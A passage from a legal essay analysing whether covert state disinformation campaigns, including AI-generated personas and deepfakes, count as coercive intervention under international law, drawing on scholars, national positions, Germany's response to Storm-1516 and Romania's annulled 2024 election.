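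Wheatley tries to show that propaganda can be coercive in the ordinary meaning of the word, without borrowing from the law of fraud. He distinguishes coercion of the will, the body and the mind. A gunman who says "your money or your life" coerces the will. If he marches his victim to a cash machine and forces her finger onto her phone, he coerces the body. Coercion of the mind destroys a person's capacity to decide for herself. Brainwashing is the classic example. Controlling a partner in a similar way has been a crime in English law since 2015, but the offence requires a pattern of behaviour over time.

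Wheatley then imagines an intelligence agency releasing a convincing fake video of a socially conservative President Jones engaged in unlawful sexual acts, shortly before an election. He concludes that this is manipulation and not coercion, because the voters still decide, though on false information. But he would find a sustained campaign unlawful if it aimed to pollute public debate so badly that people could no longer make a meaningful choice, or to make one story so dominant that they saw only one sensible option. The campaign would not have to succeed, as long as a reasonable observer would conclude that this was its aim.

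A year later, Wheatley took a broader view in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* (2020), where he treats fake news as coercive whenever a state designs it to get the electorate to vote differently. On this view, the Jones video would be unlawful, and so would the fabricated accusation against James Talarico in Texas, if Russia was responsible for it and meant it to change votes.

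The narrower version is more consistent. In both papers, Wheatley defines coercion as acting to make sure the target does something. A fake video may lose a candidate some votes, but whoever releases it cannot be sure of the result. The 2020 conclusion therefore seems to need a looser definition than the one he gives.

The 2019 test has the opposite problem, because hardly any campaign could meet it. Wheatley thought that before the internet, an outside power could almost never control the information available in another state. Social media make this easier, but a foreign state would still have to crowd out television, newspapers, party leaflets and conversations at work. The comparison with an abusive partner also has limits, because an abuser usually has some hold over the victim, such as money, a shared home or fear, whereas a voter can close the app. It would work better for a captive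 audience, such as the people of an occupied town whose only radio station belongs to the occupier.

Ido Kilovaty, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium* (2024), accepts that disinformation does not meet the traditional test of coercion. Russia gave the United States no ultimatum in 2016 and forced no decision on it. He therefore proposes new standards that would also prohibit significant disruption or manipulation of another state's political process. He asks whether misinforming a state's citizens until they demand a new policy is just "coercion with an extra step". He acknowledges that his proposal would change the law, and it has little official support. Milanovic found that every government that had recently published its view of the rule had kept the coercion requirement.

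### Whose will the rule protects

All the arguments for including deception assume that a state which deceives another country's voters acts against the country itself. That assumption needs its own justification, because the rule protects states, not individual voters. If state A's agents bully a shopkeeper in state B, they may violate the shopkeeper's human rights without coercing B. In treaty law, pressure on an individual invalidates a state's consent only when that person represents the state.

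Lipovský answers that an electorate differs from a collection of private people because voters choose who holds the state's offices. A campaign that changes how they vote affects the state indirectly, and most of the experts behind the 2017 manual accepted that an indirect link between the act and its effect is enough. Lipovský concedes that this remains theoretical until more governments say they agree.

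Nicholas Tsagourias argues that a government gets its authority from the people, who have a right under international law to determine their own political future. In an election, the rule against intervention therefore protects the process by which the people form their will, and a foreign state that takes control of that process intervenes even if it never contacts the government. Ohlin also relied on self-determination, concluding that Russia may well have violated international law in 2016, though not for the reason most lawyers gave. This is consistent with his doubts about coercion, since he does not have to show that voters were compelled, only that outsiders took part in a choice that belonged to Americans.

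The people's-will argument overcomes the objection that A's personas targeted the wrong victim, but not Roscini's point, because the people's will can also be misled without being coerced. To win, B must show separately that the people can be the victim and that their will was coerced.

Whether the rule protects the will of the government or of the people matters most when a campaign supports those already in power, as the Russian radio campaign in the Central African Republic seems to have done. If the rule protects the government's will, a president who welcomes the broadcasts has consented to them, so there is no intervention. If it protects the people's will, the broadcasts may wrong listeners even though their government welcomes them. But governments bring claims on behalf of states, so a complaint would probably have to wait until the government changed.

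The rule against intervention protects dictatorships as well as democracies. A theory that bases the rule on the people's will has trouble explaining what the rule protects in a one-party state, where nobody asks the people what they want. The theory might even favour a foreign broadcaster that tells them what their government hides. At most, the theory plausibly supports special protection for elections and referendums, where the people do make a decision for the state.

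Many campaigns target both leaders and the public. Smulders (2026), in *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, describes a two-track approach in which disinformation aims to compromise leaders' decisions and shape public opinion at the same time. In such a case, a court could consider the pressure on the government without deciding whether influencing the public alone can be coercion.

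### Which features of a campaign matter

Every candidate, newspaper and lobby group tries to persuade voters. If that were coercion, all political speech would be coercive, and so would much open diplomacy. In April 2016 President Barack Obama urged the British to stay in the European Union and warned that Britain would be at the "back of the queue" for an American trade deal if it left. Wheatley has no doubt that this was interference in British politics. Because Obama's statement combined a request with a warning of consequences, it looks more like extortion than anything A's personas do, but it was also an open statement of policy that voters could accept or reject. Anyone who argues that the personas are unlawful has to identify how they differ from these kinds of persuasion.

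Falsehood is a poor test of whether persuasion has become coercion. Wheatley holds that factual information never breaks the rule against intervention, but true material can do more damage than lies. The emails that hackers took from the Democratic National Committee in 2016 hurt Hillary Clinton because they were real. A test based on falsehood would also require judges to separate lies from exaggeration and opinion in the middle of a foreign election campaign. Lies also don't necessarily coerce, since politicians lie to their own voters fairly often and those voters are still considered free to choose.

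Hidden identity is a better candidate because it separates A's personas from ordinary politics. Citizens have a right to take part in their own election and foreign governments do not, and a disguise hides which of them is speaking. Corn adds that the target state can put open influence in context and answer it, which a covert campaign is meant to prevent. Still, a voter who hears a good argument for lower taxes from a fake neighbour may be right about taxes despite being mistaken about the neighbour. Concealment is strong evidence that a state knew its conduct was objectionable, but weaker evidence that anyone lost control of a decision.

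Political parties everywhere target voters with personalized messages. Kilovaty worries that foreign actors could manipulate election results with messages tailored to voters' personalities. A more specific danger is that other people don't see these messages, so opponents cannot answer them. For example, people who read one of the French advertising agency's slanted news sites would not easily find out what its other sites told other readers. But it is hard to argue that an unanswered message compels the person who reads it.

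Volume comes closest to control because enough of it can remove alternatives. In a 1968 study of propaganda law, B. S. Murty distinguished persuasion, which leaves people a number of options, from coercion, which sharply restricts those options. A state that gets opponents' accounts suspended by filing thousands of false complaints, or knocks a party's website offline, takes away views voters could otherwise have heard. Ordinary posting rarely does this. In a country with tens of millions of voters, even a thousand fake accounts leave people with many other sources.

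These comparisons suggest a workable line. A campaign is coercive if it takes away something that voters or officials could otherwise have done or heard, but not if it only gives them another reason, good or bad, to decide one way. Lies and disguises would then be coercive only when they take something away in this sense. This line fits the vote-count hack and the control model, and it excludes ordinary political argument. One drawback is that a lie that wins an election would be lawful, while a hack that changes a few hundred ballots would not. Most of the campaigns that investigators documented in 2025 and 2026 would also not count as coercive. Readers who find these results unacceptable have good reason to prefer Corn's test, or Kilovaty's call for a new one.

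### Whether AI changes the kind of act

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, Benincasa (2023) argued that AI makes disinformation faster and cheaper and also changes who runs campaigns, how they behave and what they produce. Until then, the legal debate had mostly been about distribution through bots, trolls and targeted advertising, but generative AI automated the content as well.

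Most uses of AI don't change the legal answer, so a false rumour has the same status whether a person or a language model writes it. Realistic fakes are a partial exception, because they can imitate the state itself. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky apparently advising his country to surrender. Anyone who believed it would have taken it for an instruction from the head of state. The sender of such a fake order is trying to exercise the government's authority in its place, which is much closer to control than trying to win an argument is.

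The number of messages can also matter legally, even if each message is the same as before. Wheatley's 2019 test depends on whether a campaign is sustained and whether one story dominates, and cheap labour makes both easier to achieve. A state that could once afford two hundred fake accounts may now be able to run the very large operation needed to meet the test.

The best argument that AI makes persuasion a different kind of act is that it can hold a conversation. A poster, a broadcast or a troll's comment is the same for everyone who sees it, but an AI persona can ask a voter what worries her, answer each of her doubts, remember what she said and come back the next evening. States could always do this with human agents, but only for the few people who were worth the expense. If a voter came to rely on such a persona as a friend, the relationship might begin to resemble the pattern of control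 that English law punishes between partners. That would take real dependence, which a ten-minute argument with a stranger online does not create. There is still little evidence that states use AI in this way, so the argument rests mainly on what the technology allows.

### Six cases

The table applies both models to six operations that A might carry out against B, assuming that A acts deliberately and on a substantial scale.

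| What A does | Extortion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an openly labelled state chatbot | No | No |
| Uses covert personas that make true arguments | No | Probably not |
| Uses covert personas to spread a fabricated scandal | No | Disputed |
| Spreads false polling dates | No | Probably yes |
| Incites a riot | Only if A offers to stop in return for something | Yes, if the aim is violent overthrow or civil strife |
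| Publishes a deepfake of its troops massing, with a demand | Yes | Not needed |

*The labelled chatbot.* A offers B's voters a chatbot that openly belongs to A's government and argues for A's preferred candidate. Voters know its source and can ignore it, and B's government can reply. The chatbot is like a foreign radio station, and even Corn would not treat it as unlawful intervention. Giving false answers would be worse conduct, but it would not make the chatbot more coercive.

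*Covert personas with true arguments.* The personas from the original example now make only accurate claims. Writers who would treat some persuasion as coercion disagree about this case. Wheatley's exemption for factual information would seem to protect the posts. Corn and Schmitt care about the disguise, so B would have an argument under their approach. B's best point is that several thousand invented citizens give the false impression that many people in B hold this opinion, even when every argument they make is true. But voters who are misled about what their neighbours think can still disagree with them, so the control model probably does not cover this deception.

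*Covert personas with a fabricated scandal.* The two sides disagree directly on this case. Under Corn's presumption and Wheatley's 2020 article, the campaign is unlawful. Wheatley's 2019 paper would require a sustained effort to undermine voters' capacity to choose, and Roscini and the 2017 manual suggest that voters are misled but not compelled. Timing gives B its strongest argument. If the scandal breaks the night before the vote, the candidate cannot answer and voters cannot check, so A has both lied and removed the chance of correction. The 2013 manual probably set its example on the eve of an election for this reason.

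*False polling dates.* A's accounts tell supporters of one party that voting takes place on Wednesday, when the polls close on Tuesday. Voters who believe this keep the same preference but turn up on Wednesday and cannot vote. The effect is the same as deleting their names from the electoral roll, which nearly everyone would call coercive. This argument does not depend on treating deception in general as coercion. A would correctly reply that anyone can look up the date, but people who have no reason to doubt a message do not check it. This is B's strongest case among those that consist only of speech about an election.

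*Incitement to riot.* The ban on inciting revolt abroad is much older than the modern rule against intervention. Smulders traces the prohibition of subversive propaganda to the French Revolution, and Emer de Vattel had already condemned the practice in 1758. The 1970 Declaration forbids states to incite the violent overthrow of another state's regime or to interfere in its civil strife. The 2017 *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which otherwise excludes propaganda from the ban on intervention, says that propaganda designed to cause civil unrest would probably be unlawful.

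This is hard to reconcile with the idea that influencing voluntary acts is never coercive, since rioters act voluntarily too. The better explanation is that the organiser uses the crowd to attack B's control of its own streets, much as a state does when it funds rebels. The accounts that urged Iranians to storm Evin Prison and bring down their government would fall under this ban if a state ran them, even though no crowd came. Inciting a single night's riot over fuel prices is a less clear case, because the riot would threaten public order but not the government.

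*The troop deepfake.* A demands that B withdraw from a defence treaty and releases an AI-generated video of A's tanks gathering at the border, where there are none. This is a clear case of coercion-as-extortion, even though the tanks are fake. Milanovic concludes that a state coerces its victim even when it threatens an invasion it has no intention of launching. The threat is coercive because A meant it to change B's decision and B had reasonable grounds to take it seriously. A threat of force also directly violates the UN Charter.

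The result depends on whose troops the video shows. If A secretly fakes a video of a third country's troops at B's border, hoping that B will panic and ask A for protection, A has threatened nobody. B's government has made a bad decision based on false information, so the disagreement between Corn and Roscini applies again, except that here the deceived party is a government.

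## What states say the rule forbids, and how they have responded to real campaigns

Governments' readings of the non-intervention rule matter more than scholars' because states make customary international law. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a UN research institute's book on cyber talks at the UN, lists 37 states that have published national positions. Almost every government that discusses elections treats hacking a vote count as unlawful intervention. They disagree about campaigns that only try to change voters' minds. Governments that have faced such campaigns have tended to condemn them without calling them illegal.

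### Hacking the vote

Governments give similar examples of what the rule forbids. The United States, Israel, Australia, the Czech Republic and New Zealand all mention manipulating election results, and Denmark gives the example of altering electronic ballots. The United Kingdom (2022) adds operations that stop people from registering to vote. Canada (2022) describes hackers disabling an election commission days before the vote, so that many citizens cannot vote. Iran (2020) also lists "cyber manipulation of elections", so the agreement extends beyond Western states. Most of these texts are in the CCDCOE collection.

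Governments agree much less about why such a hack is coercive. For the Netherlands, Norway and Estonia, coercion means making a state do something it would not otherwise do. Australia, the Czech Republic and New Zealand define it as depriving a state of control over its own affairs, which is close to Milanovic's coercion-as-control. The United Kingdom moved towards the second view in 2022, when it argued that an operation can be coercive even if nobody can name a specific act that it forced the target to take or prevented it from taking.

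The narrower definition fits a hacked vote count badly, because officials who unknowingly announce a false total have not changed any policy. CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* has this problem, since it describes election manipulation as a possible breach if the aim is to make the state change a government policy against its will. Read literally, that would not cover a state that rigs an election simply because it likes one candidate, though Austria probably did not intend this.

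### Influencing the voter

The broader definition could easily cover propaganda, and some governments that use it expressly exclude it. The Czech government's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* excludes propaganda unless it breaks another specific rule, such as the ban on inciting genocide. Canada also excludes propaganda. Denmark excludes persuasion and also requires the act to be designed to have "a decisive impact" on a matter reserved to the target state.

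None of these three governments distinguishes between open and covert persuasion. State B's lawyers could argue that the exceptions cover only governments speaking under their own names, since Canada and Denmark list persuasion beside public diplomacy and criticism. But the wording doesn't limit the exceptions to open speech, and "propaganda" has long included material with a hidden source.

Norway (2021) also excludes activities that are merely persuasive, but it treats "hack and leak" operations as a breach if they aim to alter an election result. In such operations, a state steals confidential information and publishes it to influence public opinion. The 2016 leak of Democratic National Committee emails would fit this description, so Norway does not share Wheatley's exemption for factual information.

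The German government went further in 2021. It said a state could use online disinformation to incite riots or civil strife that significantly impede an election, and it compared the effect to that of supporting insurgents. This reasoning stays close to the 1986 judgment on the contras. The government also said an operation could amount to intervention if it aims at and results in a substantive disturbance of the political system, for example by significantly eroding public trust in state institutions or dissuading large groups from voting.

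That last example matters because some campaigns try to keep people from voting. Lipovský quotes Schmitt's view that the Russian trolls of 2016 wanted some Americans not to vote. Under Germany's position, a campaign like that could be unlawful even if it only used words, but B would have to show that it worked on a significant scale. Germany also warned against assuming coercion too early and admitted that abstract criteria were hard to write.

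Austria gives a hypothetical example in which State A spreads false stories that State B's government is corrupt, intending to sow distrust among the population. The government eventually resigns, which causes a political crisis. Austria concludes that A has violated the rule, even though the campaign involves no riot, hacking or demand.

The example is hard to reconcile with the rest of Austria's paper, which counts disinformation as intervention if the aim is to "compel another state to involuntarily change its behaviour". In the example, A only wants to sow distrust, and the campaign seems to become a breach because the government resigns. Austria does not explain whether the same lies would be lawful if the government stayed in office. It does protect officials who openly criticise another country's human rights record, for instance on social media.

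Poland holds that a wide-scale, targeted disinformation campaign may break the rule, particularly if it causes civil unrest to which the state has to respond. New Zealand gives the example of a prolonged, coordinated disinformation operation that significantly undermines public health efforts in a pandemic, while its election examples involve altered tallies or people being unable to vote. The distinction between health and election disinformation is reasonable, because lies can obstruct a government's vaccination policy, but a government has no right to a particular election result. Italy said in 2021 that influence on voting behaviour needs more study, partly because its coercive effect is hard to measure.

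The table applies some of these positions to A's personas, which argue for A's preferred candidate and do nothing else.

| Position | What it covers | Do the personas break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Czech Republic, Denmark | Coercion, but not persuasion | No |
| Norway | Hacked material released to alter a result | Only if they spread such material |
| United Kingdom | Covert operations that coercively interfere with elections | Probably not, since its election examples all involve disrupted systems |
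| Germany | Disinformation that leads to unrest, or operations that seriously damage the political system | Not without such effects |
| Poland | Wide-scale, targeted disinformation | Possibly, if they lie |
| Austria | Large-scale disinformation meant to compel a change | Possibly, if they lie |
| Iran | Engineering public opinion on the eve of an election | Yes |

### Positions since 2025

Recent positions have done little to settle the dispute over disinformation. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) kept the government's earlier examples of intervention. According to the foreign ministry's notice, *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), the update focused on collective countermeasures, humanitarian law and due diligence (a state's responsibility for harmful activity from its territory).

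Thailand and South Korea also published positions in 2025. Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) summarises them as mostly about sovereignty and armed conflict, though South Korea restated that no state may intervene in another's domestic affairs. Belgium and Slovenia published theirs after the UN talks ended in 2025.

New Zealand's updated statement does not mention AI, and neither do the passages on intervention from Germany, Austria, the United Kingdom or the United States, though Austria accepts that future technology may require governments to clarify the law. In most cases the omission makes little difference, because the rule applies whatever the medium. It leaves a gap only where AI does something these governments did not consider, such as holding thousands of private conversations with voters at once.

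A UN working group open to all member states met from 2021 to 2025, but its final report did not define coercion. Gronke and Steinbrecher found that the agreed language on intervention barely changed in that time. Singapore and Estonia named interference with electoral processes as a possible violation, and Mexico named election manipulation "through cyber methods".

### Russia, China and Iran

Iran's 2020 statement, issued by its armed forces, makes the broadest claims of any position here. It gives "engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" as an example of gross intervention and treats mass messages meant to change voters' choices as forbidden. It also condemns every technique, however subtle, for disrupting another state's political, social or economic order. Much of the influence work abroad that Iranian state bodies planned with Claude would violate this standard.

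In the same statement, Iran claims that every state has a right to develop and use its information system and mass media without intervention. It treats as unlawful any measure that impedes a state's control systems or its exercise of sovereignty over them. This could well cover foreign tools that help Iranians get around censorship. Iran's theory therefore protects voters from foreign manipulation and protects the government's control over what they can read.

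Russia argues that existing law has gaps and that states need a new treaty. Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela support its draft on "international information security". Russian officials use "information security" to cover content as well as networks. Russia and Iran argued at the UN that only a binding treaty can make states accountable for breaking the law in cyberspace. A state that takes this view can denounce foreign influence as interference and still deny that current law gives other states much of a claim against it.

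China accepts that non-intervention applies in cyberspace but has been reluctant to spell out how, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project. At the UN, China emphasised sovereignty, on which it had published a separate paper. China, Russia and Iran were also among the states that opposed specific language on human rights in the UN reports, arguing that other UN bodies should handle the subject. Many other governments wanted such language, especially on privacy and freedom of expression.

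Many democracies have kept the rule narrow, partly because a broad ban on influencing another country's public could also cover foreign broadcasters, support for local journalists and criticism of a rigged election. The United Kingdom said in 2022 that all states are free to make their views known about elections elsewhere, even when the message is unwelcome. Iran's position is still evidence of what a state believes the law to be, and a court would have to consider it, but it would be weak support for a general custom while so many governments reject it.

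### Who has not spoken

Nineteen of the 37 states with national positions are in Europe, counting Russia. Kenya is the only African state among them, and there are no Arab states. Pakistan has published a position but India has not. No Pacific island state has published one either, although Fiji and Vanuatu have announced that they are preparing positions.

Regional texts fill some of these gaps. In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members, and the European Union adopted a common declaration for its 27. The EU told the UN group that more than a hundred states had published their views individually or collectively, but most belong to one of the two organisations. A joint text is weak evidence on a question that divides the states that adopted it. Among EU members, the Czech Republic excludes propaganda from the rule, while Austria condemns a campaign of false corruption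 stories. The African Union's position refers to "instruments of information" but leaves open when their use becomes coercive.

Several countries that investigators have described as targets, including Moldova, Malaysia and the Central African Republic, have no national position. Writing one takes specialist lawyers, and many governments asked for help with this during the UN talks. Claims about what "states" think of disinformation therefore rest mostly on the views of fairly wealthy ones.

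### Germany and Storm-1516

In December 2025 Germany responded to a campaign of the kind its 2021 position discusses. Storm-1516, the Russia-linked group that researchers later connected to the Talarico video, had targeted the federal election of 23 February 2025. Its targets included Robert Habeck, the Greens' candidate for chancellor, and Friedrich Merz, the conservative candidate, according to Connor (2025), in *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*. Fake videos of ballot fraud appeared days before the vote, and two days before it the government said its security agencies had identified them as part of a Russian campaign.

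On 12 December the foreign ministry summoned Russia's ambassador, Sergei Nechayev. The ministry's spokesman, Martin Giese, told reporters that the campaign had spread deepfake image sequences, fabricated witness statements, fake investigative research and websites that imitated journalism, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage cyberattacks and election interference* (2025). He did not claim that the campaign had changed the result of the election, after which Merz, one of its main targets, became chancellor.

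Giese blamed the Two-Headed Eagle Movement and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. He said the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, supported both, according to Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat*. He also blamed the GRU for a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024. Germany called its evidence "absolutely irrefutable", according to commonspace.eu's *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation campaign*, but Giese told reporters that the ambassador did not need a lengthy presentation of it. The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd".

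The German government announced that it supported new EU sanctions on individuals, including travel bans, asset freezes and a ban on providing them with economic resources. From January 2026, Germany and its partners would monitor Russian diplomats' journeys across borders within the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine border checks. The government also planned further restrictions on Russian diplomatic staff, and Giese said that Germany would strengthen its support for Ukraine.

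At the briefing, Giese said that Russia had tried to influence and destabilise Germany's internal affairs, and called its attacks "repeated and unacceptable". Published accounts do not record any claim that Russia violated the non-intervention rule, or international law in general, through Storm-1516. Giese also announced "countermeasures", which in law are acts that would be unlawful if the other state had not committed an earlier wrong. The word is weak evidence that he was accusing Russia of breaking the law, because it also has an everyday meaning and a government can lawfully impose a travel ban without an earlier wrong.

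The omission is notable because the campaign came close to one of Germany's own examples. In 2021 the government wrote of operations that erode public trust in political institutions and processes, and in 2025 Giese said the Russian attacks aimed to weaken confidence in democratic institutions. However, the 2021 position also requires that an operation actually cause a substantive disturbance of the political system, and Germany held the election and formed a government as usual. German lawyers may have concluded that Storm-1516 intended something unlawful but did not achieve it, or they may simply have decided not to raise the issue.

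Political and security aims can explain the response without any legal theory. heise's *Taming the Problem Bear*, an article on how German authorities investigate such campaigns, describes prosecution as hopeless in most cases and the main purpose of investigating as establishing the methods, aims and responsible state. Concern about the group evidently continued after the December measures. In May 2026 the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, published a question from the Left party about another story invented by Storm-1516, which claimed that German aid money was paying for a Brazilian football stadium. The story had drawn 3.3 million views on X.

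### Romania's annulled election

In Romania the consequences were much greater than in Germany, but the public evidence against a foreign state was weaker. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 after campaigning largely on TikTok. Most polls had put him in single figures. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, and another candidate won the new election in May 2025.

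The evidence came from intelligence reports that President Klaus Iohannis declassified two days before the ruling. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, one user who paid some $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. The reports portrayed Romania as a target of Russian hybrid attacks, but included little evidence tying the TikTok accounts to the Russian state. Russia denied involvement. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream domestic party had paid for one of the online campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

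Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote on grounds of Romanian law. It found that the campaign had involved money from undeclared sources and the use of digital technology and AI without transparency and in breach of electoral rules. A constitutional court can annul an election on such grounds without deciding which state, if any, was responsible. Lipovský describes the Court as annulling the vote because of foreign interference, which is broader than the Court's stated reasons.

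The ruling did not find that Russia had violated the non-intervention rule, and Romania does not appear to have made a formal claim against Russia over the vote. Romanian officials spoke of Russian hybrid attacks, as German officials did a year later. Such a claim would have been hard to make under Romania's 2021 position, which requires a coercive act and a causal link between that act and its effect on the state.

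A lawyer for Romania could argue that the campaign took away a valid election, which is about as serious a loss of control as a democracy can suffer. Russia's lawyer would reply that Romanian judges cancelled the vote under Romanian law. The same reply could be made to Austria's example, since a government that resigns after a scandal also makes its own decision. If that reply succeeds, few disinformation campaigns could count as coercive, because they nearly always work through decisions that people in the target country make.

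### Condemning without accusing

The gap between governments' national positions and their accusations affects customary law because the two are different kinds of evidence. In a national position, a government says what it thinks the law is, usually with hypothetical examples, whereas in an accusation it applies that law to a real opponent and risks being held to the same standard. If Germany had said that Storm-1516 violated the non-intervention rule, other states could have cited this as a precedent, and Russia would have had to answer a legal claim as well as a factual one.

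Germany and Romania condemned the campaigns, so Russia could not argue that the two states accepted the campaigns as lawful. But condemnation does not show that a government thinks another has broken the law, since states also condemn lawful conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished states' policy reasons from their legal claims. By the same reasoning, when a government calls a campaign "unacceptable", a court should be slow to treat this as a claim that the campaign was illegal.

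New Zealand's statement suggests one reason for this caution. A state may always hold another politically responsible for hostile cyber activity and respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, whether or not the activity was unlawful. A government can therefore get much of what it wants by assigning political blame, without making a legal argument it could lose. Accusing another state of breaking the law would also invite demands for evidence that intelligence agencies prefer to keep secret.

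Governments may also want to protect their own freedom to act. The United Kingdom includes "influencing activities" among the routine and legitimate things states do abroad. In 2020 the US Defense Department acknowledged that there was no international consensus on the rule's precise scope, and advised its lawyers to be careful when examining proposed cyber operations. A government that runs influence campaigns has little reason to want a precedent that would make them illegal. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons mattered in Berlin, so the lack of a legal accusation is not good evidence that Germany considered Storm-1516 lawful.

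Canada and the Czech Republic have both written that further state practice and legal conviction will have to clarify the rule. Governments miss a chance to provide these whenever they condemn a campaign only in political terms. Ecuador's case against Mexico is an exception because it invokes non-intervention, but it concerns a president's open remarks, so a ruling might not decide whether a covert campaign can be coercive.

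## Intent, effect and scale

Whether state B has a case against state A for unlawful intervention depends on four questions: whether A must have intended to coerce, whether the campaign must have succeeded, how severe its effect must be, and how directly the campaign must have caused that effect. For example, B may have documents showing that A wanted to swing its election but no evidence that anyone voted differently, or it may see a sudden shift in the polls without knowing what A was trying to do.

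Governments and lawyers often conflate the questions of intent, effect and scale. Germany's 2021 position covers cyber operations that "aim at and result in a substantive disturbance" of another state's political system, a phrase that requires intent, success and severity together. When an official says that a campaign "had no effect", this could mean that nobody saw the posts or that nobody can trace their effects, and the two have different legal consequences.

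### What a state must intend

Intent is rarely in doubt when A extorts something from B, because A has to tell B what it wants. It matters much more under the control model, where A makes no demand and can later claim that the harm was an accident.

Several governments make intent part of the test for unlawful intervention. In the CCDCOE collection, Germany requires that the acting state intend to intervene, since the rule would otherwise be too broad. New Zealand, in its 2020 position, calls coercive intention "a critical element" and defines it as an intention to deprive the target of control over its inherently sovereign functions. The Netherlands defines intervention as interference "with a view to employing coercion" and says the goal must be to change the target state's behaviour. Finland asks whether a state's purpose was to compel or coerce another.

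The differences in wording would matter for a campaign that aims only at turmoil. Suppose A inflames every quarrel in B without preferring any candidate or policy. New Zealand's test could cover this, because A means to weaken B's control of its own politics. The Dutch test fits badly, because it is hard to name the change in B's behaviour that A wants. Smulders finds that most writers do not require a state to aim at a specific outcome. On her view, it does not matter whether Russia wanted a particular candidate to win in 2016, as long as it meant to undermine Americans' ability to hold an election free of outside interference.

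Costa Rica took a different approach in 2023. Under its position, an intention to coerce, the use of coercive methods or coercive effects are each enough for a breach. Read literally, this covers coercive effects that nobody intended. Costa Rica may not have meant to go that far, since its example of electoral disinformation is a campaign "seeking to mislead the electorate". Temple Law's *A Victim's Perspective on International Law in Cyberspace*, a commentary on the position, stresses the more modest point that intent to coerce is enough even if the coercion fails. Costa Rica also relies partly on a 1981 UN General Assembly declaration, adopted by 120 votes to 22 against Western opposition. Smulders notes that lawyers do not regard the declaration as reflecting customary international law.

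Milanovic gives two examples of accidental disruption. In one, state A plants malware in state B's military command system, but the malware also infects B's election commission and disrupts a vote. In the other, A deliberately hacks B's election, and the virus spreads and disrupts an election in state C. A government that requires intent would say that A did not intervene in the vote it disrupted by accident, though A may have violated that state's sovereignty. On a literal reading of Costa Rica's text, A intervened in both cases if the effects were coercive. AI personas could also affect a vote by accident. If B and C share a language, posts written for B's voters will also reach C's, who may be about to vote themselves.

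The argument for counting unintended effects is that C suffers the same harm as if A had planned it, and deserves compensation. An intent requirement also gives A an easy excuse. New Zealand partly answers this objection by accepting that one can sometimes infer intention from an operation's effects.

Milanovic argues against a test based only on effects, using pollution as an example. If smoke from State A's factories drifts into State B, B has to spend money and pass laws that it would not otherwise have chosen. Milanovic finds it difficult to call this coercion, even though A has changed B's policy. An effects-only test could also make intervention easier to prove than a breach of sovereignty, although states regard intervention as the more serious wrong.

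Milanovic thinks the law does not yet settle whether intervention requires intent, because many governments have published positions that don't mention it. But the intent requirement has much stronger support. Most of the experts behind the 2017 *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepted it, and Costa Rica's published position is unusual in that it seems not to require intent.

### Campaigns that fail

Most writers hold that a state can break the non-intervention rule even if its campaign fails. Milanovic imagines a state that pays another country's generals to stage a coup. In his view, the sponsor has intervened even if the police uncover the plot in time, and he would say the same of an election hack that the target's security services block. The 1986 judgment supports this reading because its references to "methods of coercion" and to acting "with a view to" coercion do not depend on the result.

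Caroline Krass, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, argued that requiring an operation to succeed before it counts as unlawful would perversely leave well-defended states with no legal complaint, and that the same act could be unlawful against one country and lawful against another. Most writers say that the target need not know of the operation, and Smulders similarly points out that a knowledge requirement would favour states with strong intelligence services.

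The national positions are less clear. New Zealand requires an activity to be coercive and to have "significant effects" on a protected matter, and a hack that B blocks has no such effects. Costa Rica, by contrast, states that coercion need not succeed. A court could follow the writers, but it could not yet say that governments generally agree with them.

| What A does | New Zealand's test | Costa Rica's test, read literally |
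|---|---|---|
| Deliberately changes B's vote count | Intervention | Intervention |
| Releases malware against B's army that also disrupts B's election | Not intervention, unless the effects show that A intended this too | Intervention, if the effects were coercive |
| Tries to change B's vote count, but B blocks the hack | Probably not intervention | Intervention |
| Tries to coerce B with false stories that nobody reads | Not intervention | Possibly intervention, because A's intent may be enough |

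The unread stories raise a problem for the majority view. Lahmann, whom Smulders quotes, describes a disinformation campaign against a state's public health efforts during a pandemic "that no one notices or takes up". He concludes that it has no coercive effect and so does not violate the rule. His conclusion seems inconsistent with the coup example, since both operations failed completely.

Asking why the operation failed can reconcile the two. The generals could have seized power, and the hack could have changed the count, if B had not stopped them, but the unread posts could not have coerced anyone even if B had done nothing. A failed attempt would then qualify as intervention if it had a real capacity to take control away from B. This is close to Smulders's own view, which requires that a coercive effect was foreseeable or likely, but not that the operation succeeded.

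On this approach, B would have a claim if a platform removed A's accounts an hour before they were due to send false polling dates to two million voters, but not if the accounts had posted for a year to a few dozen followers. A plan that nobody carried out is an even weaker basis for a claim. The campaign plans that users at Iranian state institutions drafted with Claude are evidence of what they wanted, but drafting a plan does not yet affect another state.

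Incitement may need separate treatment, because a state can incite people who then do not act. The calls to free the prisoners at Evin drew no crowd, but one reached enough people that Lahmann's point about unnoticed campaigns would not clearly excuse it.

Even where a failed intervention is still unlawful, its failure affects what the intervening state owes. Milanovic notes that reparation depends on the injury, so a state that blocked an attack would recover less than one that had to repeat its election.

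### How much effect is enough

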